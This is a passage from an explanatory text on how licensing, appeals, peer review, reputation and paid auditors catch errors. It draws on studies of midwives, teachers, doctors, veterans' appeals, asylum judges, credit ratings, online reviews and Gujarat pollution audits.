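Licensing seems to have done much less for New York City's schools. *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared newly hired teachers by their pupils' test scores, adjusting for the pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. In mathematics, uncertified teachers did as well as certified ones. So did the Teaching Fellows, who were career changers and graduates who started teaching after a seven-week summer course and took certification classes on the job. In reading, the Fellows' pupils scored 0.01 standard deviations lower than those of certified teachers. No statistically significant difference between any group and certified teachers exceeded 0.02 standard deviations.

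Teachers with the same certification status differed far more from one another. In elementary school mathematics, the best quarter of teachers raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter. If teachers' effectiveness follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.13. A head teacher choosing between two candidates, one from each of two groups whose averages differ by 0.02, would then pick the better teacher 54% of the time by always choosing the one from the higher-scoring group. Kane and colleagues found that a teacher's first two years in the classroom were a more reliable guide than certification, and suggested keeping only the most effective teachers. That requires a way to measure each teacher's work, which schools have for mathematics but most professions lack.

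Fewer than 15% of applicants to the Fellows programme became Teaching Fellows, so the city had replaced one screening process with another. The results therefore do not show that anyone can teach. Kane and colleagues also could not assign teachers to classes at random, and test scores cover only part of what pupils learn.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examines a large online platform for home improvement services. Customers responded more to a tradesperson's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. States with stricter licensing requirements had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied and did not buy more services. Customer satisfaction is a weak test of safety, however, because an electrician's customer can see whether the lights work but not whether the wiring will start a fire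 years later.

### Why the results differ

The midwifery laws introduced licensing, whereas the home repair study compared stricter rules with looser ones. A basic licence can exclude the most dangerous practitioners, but each further requirement is likely to exclude people closer to the average. Anderson and colleagues cite several studies in which stricter rules had little effect on health. Air force recruits from states with the toughest requirements for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, though there was evidence that the requirements raised the price of basic dental care.

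The effect of licensing also depends on what the rules require. Infection after childbirth caused about half of maternal deaths in 1900, and a short course could teach midwives cleanliness and when to call a doctor. Nobody has identified an equally simple lesson that separates good teachers from bad ones.

Licensing can also reduce the number of workers, and some customers may then go without help or turn to someone worse. Suppose that midwives cause or fail to prevent 6.5 deaths per 1,000 births on average before licensing, that licensed midwives would have 5, and that women with no help would have 15. If $x$ is the share of women who lose access to a midwife, licensing saves lives only if

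$$5(1-x) + 15x < 6.5,$$

so only if fewer than 15% lose access. Above that, every remaining midwife is better and more women die.

Anderson and colleagues found no sign of such a shortage. They estimated that licensing added 11.6 professional midwives per 100,000 women of childbearing age, compared with an average of 74, but the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The census rarely counted the untrained neighbours and relatives who attended births, so nobody knows how many stopped. A licence can also increase supply by giving workers a recognised way to practise. Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20–30% when American states began to license midwives who were not nurses, and found little evidence that this affected mothers' or babies' health.

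When workers are scarce, officials may change the route to a licence instead of leaving posts empty. After New York State tightened its requirements for teachers, the uncertified share of New York City's new teachers fell from 60% to 7% in five years, while the share with alternative certification, including the Teaching Fellows, rose from 2% to 36%.

### Discipline by one's own profession

Doctors usually judge complaints about other doctors, because outsiders often can't tell whether a treatment was reasonable. But doctors may sympathise with an accused colleague, or want to protect the profession's reputation. Skating judges favour skaters from their own country even though their marks are public, so similar loyalties probably affect doctors too.

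Severe sanctions were rare among the doctors Tamblyn and colleagues followed. Of the 696 upheld complaints, 71 led to recommendations for counselling, training or discipline, or one for every 318 years of practice. The rest led to warnings, and no complaint led immediately to the loss of a licence. This doesn't prove that the authorities were lenient, because the doctors were early in their careers and over half of the upheld complaints concerned attitude or communication, for which revoking a licence would usually be excessive.

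Tamblyn and colleagues cite complaint rates for American states from 2001 to 2003 that range from 0.02 complaints per physician in Wisconsin to 0.20 in Alabama. Differences in the quality of doctors are unlikely to explain the whole tenfold gap. Patients in Alabama may have found it easier to complain, or the board there may have counted complaints differently.

Rates of discipline would be no easier to interpret, because they depend on how often doctors misbehave, how often someone reports it and how often the board acts. Suppose that two states each have two cases of misconduct per 100 doctors a year. In the first, people report half the cases and the board acts on a fifth of the reports. In the second, people report a tenth of the cases and the board acts on all of them. Both boards discipline 0.2 doctors per 100, so comparing their rates would not show that the first ignores most reports.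 Chance alone could also easily make the annual total vary between 2 and 11 in a state with 2,000 doctors and the Canadian rate of action.

A low rate of upheld complaints may reflect more careful judgement. Doctors in Quebec had about half as many upheld complaints as similar doctors in Ontario, but examination scores predicted those complaints better in Quebec. Quebec's investigators may have upheld mainly complaints that reflected real weaknesses, though differences in who complained could produce the same pattern. Such variation shows that a clean record means less in some places than in others.

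Boards could protect more patients by identifying the most dangerous doctors early. *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* reports that a small proportion of practitioners account for up to half of claims. Some of this concentration is luck, since about 8% of doctors in Canada would have accounted for half of the 696 upheld complaints there even if the complaints had fallen purely at random. In *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019) built a prediction algorithm from Australian records on 715,415 people to find practitioners with a persistently higher risk. A regulator could use such predictions to decide whom to check or retrain, but expelling people for complaints they have not yet received would be unfair.

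### Do licences protect the public or the profession?

Critics argue that licensing mainly protects people who already have a licence. According to research that Anderson and colleagues cite, licence holders earn 11–18% more than comparable workers without one, presumably because licensing limits competition. Established practitioners also have a reason to support requirements that fall mostly on newcomers.

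The midwifery laws are a good example of doctors' self-interest. Doctors blamed midwives for deadly infections after childbirth, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors were more likely to carry infections from other patients, and they often used forceps unnecessarily. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political power to resist the doctors' campaign.

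Defenders of licensing can reply that the laws saved lives, whatever the doctors' motives were. Several states prohibited midwives from using forceps, and some also prohibited internal examinations. These rules sent difficult and profitable cases to doctors, but they may also have prevented injuries and infections. Higher earnings may partly repay the cost of training, so they don't prove that licensing is a racket.

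This reply is strongest for basic licences in dangerous work and much weaker for stricter requirements that raise prices without improving results. Voluntary certification would show customers who had passed while leaving them free to choose a cheaper practitioner. But it protects only people who look for the certificate and understand it, and many of the platform's customers focused more on reviews.

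## Appeal: review of a decision by a higher body

A doctor who loses his licence can usually ask a court to overturn the medical board's decision. In an appeal, the losing side asks a higher body to look for mistakes in the decision, and that body has the power to change the result. An appeal court usually reads the record of the first hearing, without hearing the witnesses again, and decides whether the judge made an error that mattered. A doctor giving a second opinion, by contrast, examines the patient afresh and can ignore the first diagnosis. Unlike a random audit, appeals don't cover a representative sample of decisions, because the court sees only those that somebody chose to contest.

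### How far a higher court defers

Lawyers call the test for overturning a decision the standard of review. Suppose that, after a car crash, a trial judge finds that a van driver ran a red light, rules that a statute makes the driver's employer liable, and refuses to admit an expert's report because it arrived a week late. An American federal appeals court would apply a different standard to each ruling. It would interpret the statute for itself and give the judge's reading no weight. It would overturn the finding about the red light only if it was clearly wrong. The judge had discretion over whether to admit the late report, so the court would overturn the refusal only if no reasonable judge could have made that choice.

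Appeal judges have good reason to defer to the trial judge on facts, since the trial judge watched the witnesses give evidence and they have only a transcript. They have less reason to defer on law, because a statute should mean the same thing in every courtroom. So when an appeal court upholds a finding that a traffic light was red, it certifies only that a reasonable judge could have made that finding, and the appeal judges may privately think the light was green.

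### Why appeals can be cheap

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that adding an appeals court can be a cheaper way to reduce wrong verdicts than spending more on trials, because losing litigants often know whether the court made a mistake. If the people who appeal are mostly victims of error, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only a fraction of the cases. This also explains why losing litigants, rather than the higher court, choose which cases to appeal.

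Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases and get 200 wrong. The losers appeal 120 of the wrong decisions (60%) and 80 of the correct ones (10%). The appeal court reverses 70% of the wrong decisions it hears and 10% of the correct ones. It corrects 84 errors and creates 8, so the error rate falls from 20% to 12.4%. The table compares this with other ways to use the same court.

| Cases the court reviews | Number reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
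|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that losers appeal | 200 | 84 | 8 | 124 |
| A random sample of the same size | 200 | 28 | 16 | 188 |
| Every case | 1,000 | 140 | 80 | 140 |

Reviewing every case would take five times as much work as hearing appeals and would leave more errors, because the court would overturn many correct decisions that nobody had appealed.

The appeal court reverses 92 of the 200 decisions it hears, or 46%, although only 20% of all decisions were wrong. The reversal rate is a poor measure of the error rate because it also depends on who appeals. If judges got only 100 cases wrong, and losers appealed 60% of those and about 4.4% of the correct decisions, the court would still reverse 46% of the decisions it heard. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions corrects few errors but gives a better estimate of how many there are.

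### Do losers know where the errors are?

Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, spell out two assumptions behind Shavell's argument. Litigants must know whether the trial court made an error, and the appeal court must be better at recognising errors than the trial court. The second assumption is plausible for law because appeal courts often sit in larger panels and their judges may have more experience.

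The first is harder to accept. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that Americans bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three quarters fail. If appeal courts were as accurate as the one in the example, a 25% success rate would mean that only a quarter of the appealed decisions were wrong. If 20% of all decisions were wrong, losers would then be hardly better than chance at identifying errors. But a more deferential court might reverse only 40% of wrong decisions and 1% of correct ones. The same success rate would then mean that 62% of the appealed decisions were wrong, and that losers were much better than chance at identifying errors.

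Some losing parties appeal even though they expect to fail, because they don't pay their opponent's costs or the court's. In one of Shavell's hypothetical examples, a full appeal costs society \$100,000 and a reversal is worth \$250,000, so an appeal is worthwhile only if it has at least a 40% chance of success. A preliminary review costs \$20,000 and shows whether the chance is 10% or 90%. An appeal that appears to have a 25% chance beforehand loses \$37,500 on average if the court hears it in full, but gains about \$3,400 if the court does a preliminary review first. Shavell proposes letting losing parties choose between a full appeal and the cheaper preliminary review.

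Other losing parties have a strong case and never appeal. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, point out that many people can't afford a lawyer, and that detention affects whether an immigrant appeals, however flawed the decision was. Some laws also let only one side appeal. An American wrongly denied disability benefits can contest the decision, but nobody appeals when an official wrongly grants them. Marcus and Engstrom (2026) argue that courts must therefore design processes that produce accurate decisions, as well as give procedural rights to people who can use them.

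Edward Schwartz raised a more theoretical problem in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*. If mainly the victims of error appeal, then the appeal itself is evidence of error, yet Shavell's appeal judges consider only what happened at trial. Shavell (1996) writes in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that this assumption is at the heart of Schwartz's criticisms. He had already given a good reason for it in the original article. If a court reversed every appealed decision because only victims of error appeal, all the other losers would soon appeal too.

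### How the first judge responds

An appeal court may also prevent errors, because judges don't like being overruled. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal leads to better decisions, and at little cost if judges decide well enough to avoid appeals. Chopard and colleagues show that the threat can have the opposite effect on a conscientious judge. Let $c$ be how much a judge minds an error that stands, $z$ how much he minds a reversal, and $q$ the chance that the appeal court corrects his error. In their model, where every error leads to an appeal, an error costs him $c$ if there is no appeal court. If there is one, it costs him

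$$(1-q)c + qz.$$

This is more than $c$ only if he minds a reversal more than an injustice. With $c = 10$, $z = 4$ and $q = 0.7$, his expected loss from an error drops from 10 to 5.8, so he has less reason to check the file carefully. The full model also allows for the effect of errors on crime, which makes the result less clear-cut.

The US Social Security Administration's experience gives little support to the idea that reversals teach judges much. According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, the agency had learned by the early 2000s that the reasons for remands (decisions sent back for the judge to reconsider) stayed largely the same from year to year, and that remands had not significantly changed how its judges behaved.

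### Asylum and the luck of the draw

Appeals should make decisions more consistent, since one higher court reviews the work of many judges. American asylum cases show how much inconsistency can remain. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, along with decisions by asylum officers and two levels of appeal. The legal news service JURIST (2007) reports that an applicant from China had a 76% chance of winning in the Orlando immigration court and a 7% chance in Atlanta.

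Judges may not be responsible for the whole gap, because applicants in the two cities may have had different stories or lawyers. Comparisons within one court are better evidence of differences between judges, because a clerk assigns cases to them at random. Schoenholtz and colleagues found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Applicants' chances also depended strongly on whether they had a lawyer and on the judge's gender and previous career.

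Schoenholtz and colleagues recommend better training and more effective, independent appeals, but not quotas for judges. Stronger appeals would help only with decisions that reach the higher court. Suppose that 10 of every 100 refusals by one judge are wrong, and 60% of those ten applicants appeal. Another judge gets 30 of every 100 refusals wrong, but most of those applicants have no lawyer and only 10% appeal. If the higher court corrects 70% of the errors that reach it, it will reverse about four of the first judge's wrong refusals and two of the second's, so the second judge will have the better reversal record despite making three times as many errors.

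### Panels of appeal judges

Most appeal courts hear cases in panels, partly so that the result depends less on one judge. This effect can be modest. If 70% of a court's judges would reverse a decision, a judge chosen at random would uphold it 30% of the time. A majority of three randomly chosen judges, voting independently, would uphold it 22% of the time.

Judges on an appeal panel don't vote independently. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues found that in many kinds of case, Democratic appointees voted more conservatively when they sat with two Republican appointees, and Republican appointees voted more liberally when they sat with two Democratic appointees. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), Boyd, Epstein and Martin found that male judges were more likely to side with the plaintiff in sex discrimination cases if a woman was on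 the panel. She may have persuaded them, or they may have preferred not to provoke a dissent. In either case, a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than three judges who reached the same conclusion separately.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An agency that doesn't want to rely on appeals can check its own decisions first. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals did this for years and kept records good enough to show whether it worked. The Board hears veterans' appeals of the first decision on their claims, usually for disability payments. A veteran who loses there can appeal to an independent court.

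Daniel Ho and David Marcus write in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, that each of the Board's judges must decide 25 to 30 cases a week and that a typical case involves thousands of pages. Disputed claims took an average of seven years to resolve, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. The department's inspector general estimated that 7% of the cases officials counted as resolved in one quarter of 2016 were closed because the veteran had died.

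For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they sent a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce reversals by the court. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the random selection as a natural experiment. Across nearly 600,000 cases, they found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. The estimates were precise, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

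The Board reported that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate, but the reviewers were much more lenient than the court. They objected to a judge's reasoning one sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When a veteran appealed a decision the reviewers had declared free of error, the court reversed it or sent it back nearly three quarters of the time.

With that accuracy rate, the review was almost certain to achieve little. If reviewers object to six drafts in 100 and the judge corrects all six, the share of appealed decisions that the court sends back can fall by only about six percentage points, unless veterans appeal those six unusually often. The reviewers could have done more only by finding more errors, and each one would have lowered the Board's accuracy rate. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because reporting high accuracy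 conflicted with correcting errors. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues say the Board used the programme to "mollify" Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames had run the review office, so he knew it well and may also have had grievances, but the comparison of randomly selected cases doesn't depend on his opinion.

The court's figures don't show that most of the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans choose which ones to appeal. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that errors were about as common in unappealed decisions as in all decisions, which counts against Shavell's premise. If veterans had known where the errors were, the unappealed decisions should have contained fewer, as in the worked example, where 10% of unappealed decisions are wrong compared with 20% overall. The premise could still be partly true, because the lenient reviewers may have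 missed the kinds of error that prompt veterans to appeal.

The programme had changed little by the time Curda (2023) reported on it to a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits*, on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, and most of the team had to agree on an error before they could tell the judge. The judge could ignore them, and nobody checked whether the draft had been corrected. In 2022 the Board found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under its newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The court was sending back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. Around three quarters of its reasons for doing so concerned inadequate explanations, and Board officials objected that no statute defines an adequate one.

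Ho, Marcus and Ray note that a better programme would still have to choose between well-informed insiders and more independent outsiders, as medical regulators must. An agency can also use reviews to push judges towards the results it wants. In 1984 a federal court criticised a Social Security programme for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and suggested that the programme might have been meant to get more claims refused.

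### Inspectors who check each other

Colleagues can also review each other's work without a higher body. Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* describes an experiment with the food safety inspectors of King County, which includes Seattle. The researchers randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each inspector in this group spent one day a week visiting restaurants and other food businesses with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, scored violations separately and then compared their scores.

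In 60% of these visits, the two inspectors cited different major violations, although they saw the same kitchen at the same time. The rate is high partly because a single difference anywhere on a long form counts. If the form had 25 items and inspectors disagreed on each independently, a disagreement rate of under 4% per item would produce that 60%. The pairs often agreed about the danger to customers but not about which rule it broke.

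According to Stanford Law School, Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, argue from this work that peer review can make officials' decisions more consistent. Unlike the Board's reviewers, inspectors could look in the refrigerator together and settle a disagreement within minutes, and they were not producing an accuracy rate for Congress. But agreement alone wouldn't make their scores accurate, so an agency would still need to check the scores against something like a thermometer reading.

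### Error and discretion

When the law gives a judge real discretion, it can be unclear what counts as an error. If a burglar could lawfully get anything from two to five years in prison, one judge might always choose two and another always five in identical cases. An appeal court that defers to judges' discretion would find no error in either judge's work, so appeals would not remove the difference. A court that defers less can bring their sentences closer together, but it is then largely replacing their judgement with its own.

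GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs acknowledged that its officials have this kind of discretion and that equally competent officials could often review the same evidence and reach different decisions. When they do, neither has necessarily made an error, and a reviewer who looks for undebatable mistakes will pass both decisions. Only a comparison of many decisions would reveal the inconsistency. In 2023, GAO made four recommendations, and the Board rejected only the one to study its judges' consistency.

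Some inconsistency may be worth tolerating. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky responded to *Refugee Roulette* by cautioning against drastic remedies and arguing that people sometimes have to live with such differences. A strict formula would make asylum decisions more uniform, but it would also stop judges from responding to facts its drafters had not foreseen. This argument is reasonable when two judges differ over a few borderline applicants. It is much weaker when one judge grants asylum to 5% of Colombians and another in the same building grants it to 88%, because most of those applicants can't have been borderline for both judges.

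## Reputation: credit ratings, online reviews and paid auditors

Most certifiers have no higher authority to correct them. If anything keeps a credit rating agency or an online seller careful, it is reputation. Reputation is the judgment other people form from a record of past work, so, unlike a licence, it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what a good practitioner must know.

Reputation works only if people keep the same identity, because a seller who can reopen under a new name leaves the old record behind. The results of the work also have to come to light eventually, and the person must have something to lose, usually future business. Suppose a rating agency can earn an extra $g$ by giving a client an undeserved grade. There is a probability $q$ that the truth comes out $T$ years later and destroys the agency's business, which is worth $V$. At an interest rate of $r$, honesty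 pays if

$$g < \frac{qV}{(1+r)^T}.$$

If the business is worth \$100 million, the chance of exposure is 5% and the interest rate is 10%, the expected loss is \$5 million if the truth comes out at once and about \$2.6 million if it takes seven years. An extra fee of \$3 million would tempt the agency only in the slower case. New competitors can also reduce the expected loss, because they make the business worth less.

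### Ratings that borrowers pay for

A bond's issuer usually pays an agency to rate it, and the agency publishes the grade free to investors. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, describe the resulting tension between investors, who want an accurate grade, and the issuer, who wants a high one because it lowers the interest on the bond. A high grade also attracts more buyers, since many pension funds may hold only bonds that the agencies call "investment grade", and not the riskier "speculative grade" or junk bonds.

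Issuers can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies what grade they would give and hiring the most generous. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, unbiased errors of the same typical size, the highest of their estimates will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

A favourable rating became more valuable in July 2005, when the Lehman bond index changed its rules. The index had classified each bond by the lower of its grades from the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), so a junk grade from either made it a junk bond. After the change, the index added Fitch's grade and used the middle of the three. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was junk, Fitch's grade could now decide how the index classified it.

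### Mortgage securities before 2008

Mortgage securities tested the agencies' reputations most severely. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell the right to the borrowers' payments in slices. Losses fell on the bottom slice first, so the top slice could be safe even if many borrowers defaulted. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) often repeated the process with slices of existing mortgage securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated \$4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and \$736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

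The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest credit rating agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to over \$6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex securities. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, describes how Moody's and S&P gave these securities the top grade, AAA, and then, from July 2007, cut the vast majority of those grades to junk. According to HousingWire, the report called the inaccurate ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis".

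A rater of such securities could be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing. For example, a pool might contain 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default in a given year, and have a top slice that loses money only if more than 25 default. If the loans default independently, the top slice loses money less than once in 100,000 years. But if 5% of the loans default in a normal year and 55% in a year when house prices collapse, which happens one year in ten, the average default rate is still 10% and the top slice loses money one year in ten. A rater who wrongly assumed independence would still have a 48% chance of collecting fees for seven years without a single failure.

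The agencies may therefore have made an honest mistake about house prices. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that incentives mattered too. At one agency, an internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the team closer to the business side, so some people there evidently had the skill to do better. The gap between the two teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

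### Competition between rating agencies

Concern for its reputation is more likely to keep a rating agency careful when it rates ordinary corporate bonds. Companies default in good years as well as bad ones, so investors can see a careless agency's mistakes accumulate. Many policymakers thought that more competition would improve these ratings further, and Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test the idea.

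Fitch was a small agency until a series of mergers that began in 1997. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in industries where Fitch gained a lot of market share and in industries where it gained little.

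Where Fitch's share was higher, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and these were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's grades also predicted default less well. In one analysis, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Issuers had little scope to play the two older agencies off against Fitch, because S&P and Moody's rated virtually every corporate bond that Fitch did.

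Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, it may have grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this and found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in those industries. They also found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. These checks make the result more credible, but it remains in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and compared Becker and Milbourn's view with the rival view that agencies do not sacrifice their reputations by inflating grades.

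The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The study also found that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

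### Five stars for nearly everyone

Online marketplaces replace the professional rater with thousands of customers, most of whom have no fee to lose. But customers choose whether to write a review, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 20% of satisfied customers review a seller but only 5% of disappointed ones do, perhaps because they want to avoid an argument. A seller who disappoints one customer in 20 will have 99% positive reviews, and one who disappoints one in five will have 94%. The second seller's score is nearly as good, even though he is four times as likely to disappoint a customer.

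Real scores can be even closer together. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, cite research in which the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback and a seller at the 10th percentile had 98.2%. Their own study followed a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming and data entry. About 82% of employers left feedback, so missing reviews were a fairly small problem. But over six years, the share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85%. The chance that two jobs picked at random would both have perfect scores therefore rose from 11% to 72%, and in those cases an employer could not tell from the stars which freelancer had done better.

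Filippas and colleagues estimated that laxer standards, rather than better work, caused more than half of the rise in freelancers' scores. They based this on a comparison of employers' star ratings with their written comments. For example, employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The platform had also begun asking employers for a private opinion, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. These private scores fell while the public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% gave four stars or more in public.

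After ten months the platform started to publish averages of the private scores, in batches so that freelancers could not tell who had marked them down. The private scores immediately began to rise, although the tone of the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because employers were still effectively anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to harm a freelancer's prospects. That reluctance can push scores up year after year. Once most people have five stars, a four-star rating looks like a warning, so a kind employer who would once have given four stars gives five, which makes four stars look even worse.

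Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces the researchers had data on, including one for home rentals. The problem is hard to fix by redesigning the rating system, because a rating that can't hurt the freelancer is of little use to the next employer.

### Stars and product tests

Reviewers have less reason to be kind about products than about people, and product ratings can be compared with laboratory tests. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, made this comparison for 1,272 products in 120 categories, using scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. According to CU Boulder (2016), of two products, the one with the higher average rating on Amazon did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. User ratings also failed to predict second-hand prices.

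One reason is that many averages rest on too few reviews. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the gap between two products with 25 reviews each has a standard error of 0.34 stars, so a lead of 4.5 to 4.3 means very little. Another reason is that customers can't observe some of the qualities that matter most. TED gives the example of a \$300 car seat that scored significantly worse than a \$50 one for crash protection and ease of use. Parents soon learn whether a seat is easy to use, but very few find out how it performs in a crash.

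Winer and Fader (2016) object to this finding in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, arguing that statistical problems made a low correlation unsurprising. Another commentary, *Imperfect Progress*, argues that reviews often greatly improve consumers' ability to judge quality, and notes that only a small minority of consumers use Consumer Reports. Buyers may also care about things that a laboratory doesn't test. These are fair reasons not to treat the other 43% of comparisons as mistakes by the reviewers. But the low correlation seems to be real, since Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, found it again.

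### Bought reviews

Sellers can also buy their reputations. Research assistants for He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2020) joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. They found about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. Sellers asked members to buy a product and post a five-star review, then refunded the price. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a commission, typically around \$6. Because the reviewers had bought the products, Amazon labelled their reviews "verified purchase".

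A study by He and colleagues followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited people to write fake reviews. After recruitment began, the products' average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews to test whether fake reviews caused extra sales, and they found a large effect.

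Sellers used fake reviews mostly for low-quality products, He and colleagues conclude. Some economists had argued that fake reviews might do no harm, because a new product with no reviews struggles to sell, however good it is, and a maker confident of its quality has the most to gain from buying its first reviews. If that were the usual reason, ratings should have held up after the buying stopped. Instead, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and the rise was steepest for new products.

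These sellers met few of the conditions that make reputation work. Almost none was a well-known brand, so they had little to lose. Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews for these products, compared with 23% for similar products that the researchers had not seen recruiting reviewers. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six days. The researchers also did not see Amazon ban the sellers or push their products down its search results. One of the researchers told Nautilus about a more promising method of detection. Sellers who buy reviews have to recruit from a fairly small pool, so their products share an unusual number of reviewers.

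Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and a British ban followed in April 2025. Language models have made convincing text almost free, but most of the cost in the trade that He and colleagues studied was refunding buyers for the product. A seller who wants the "verified purchase" label still has to pay that cost. Machine-written reviews are therefore a greater danger on sites that let people post without buying anything.

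### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

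Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned each one an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. If an auditor faked ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them.

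In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of factories in both groups, which allowed a comparison of the auditors' honesty.

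| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

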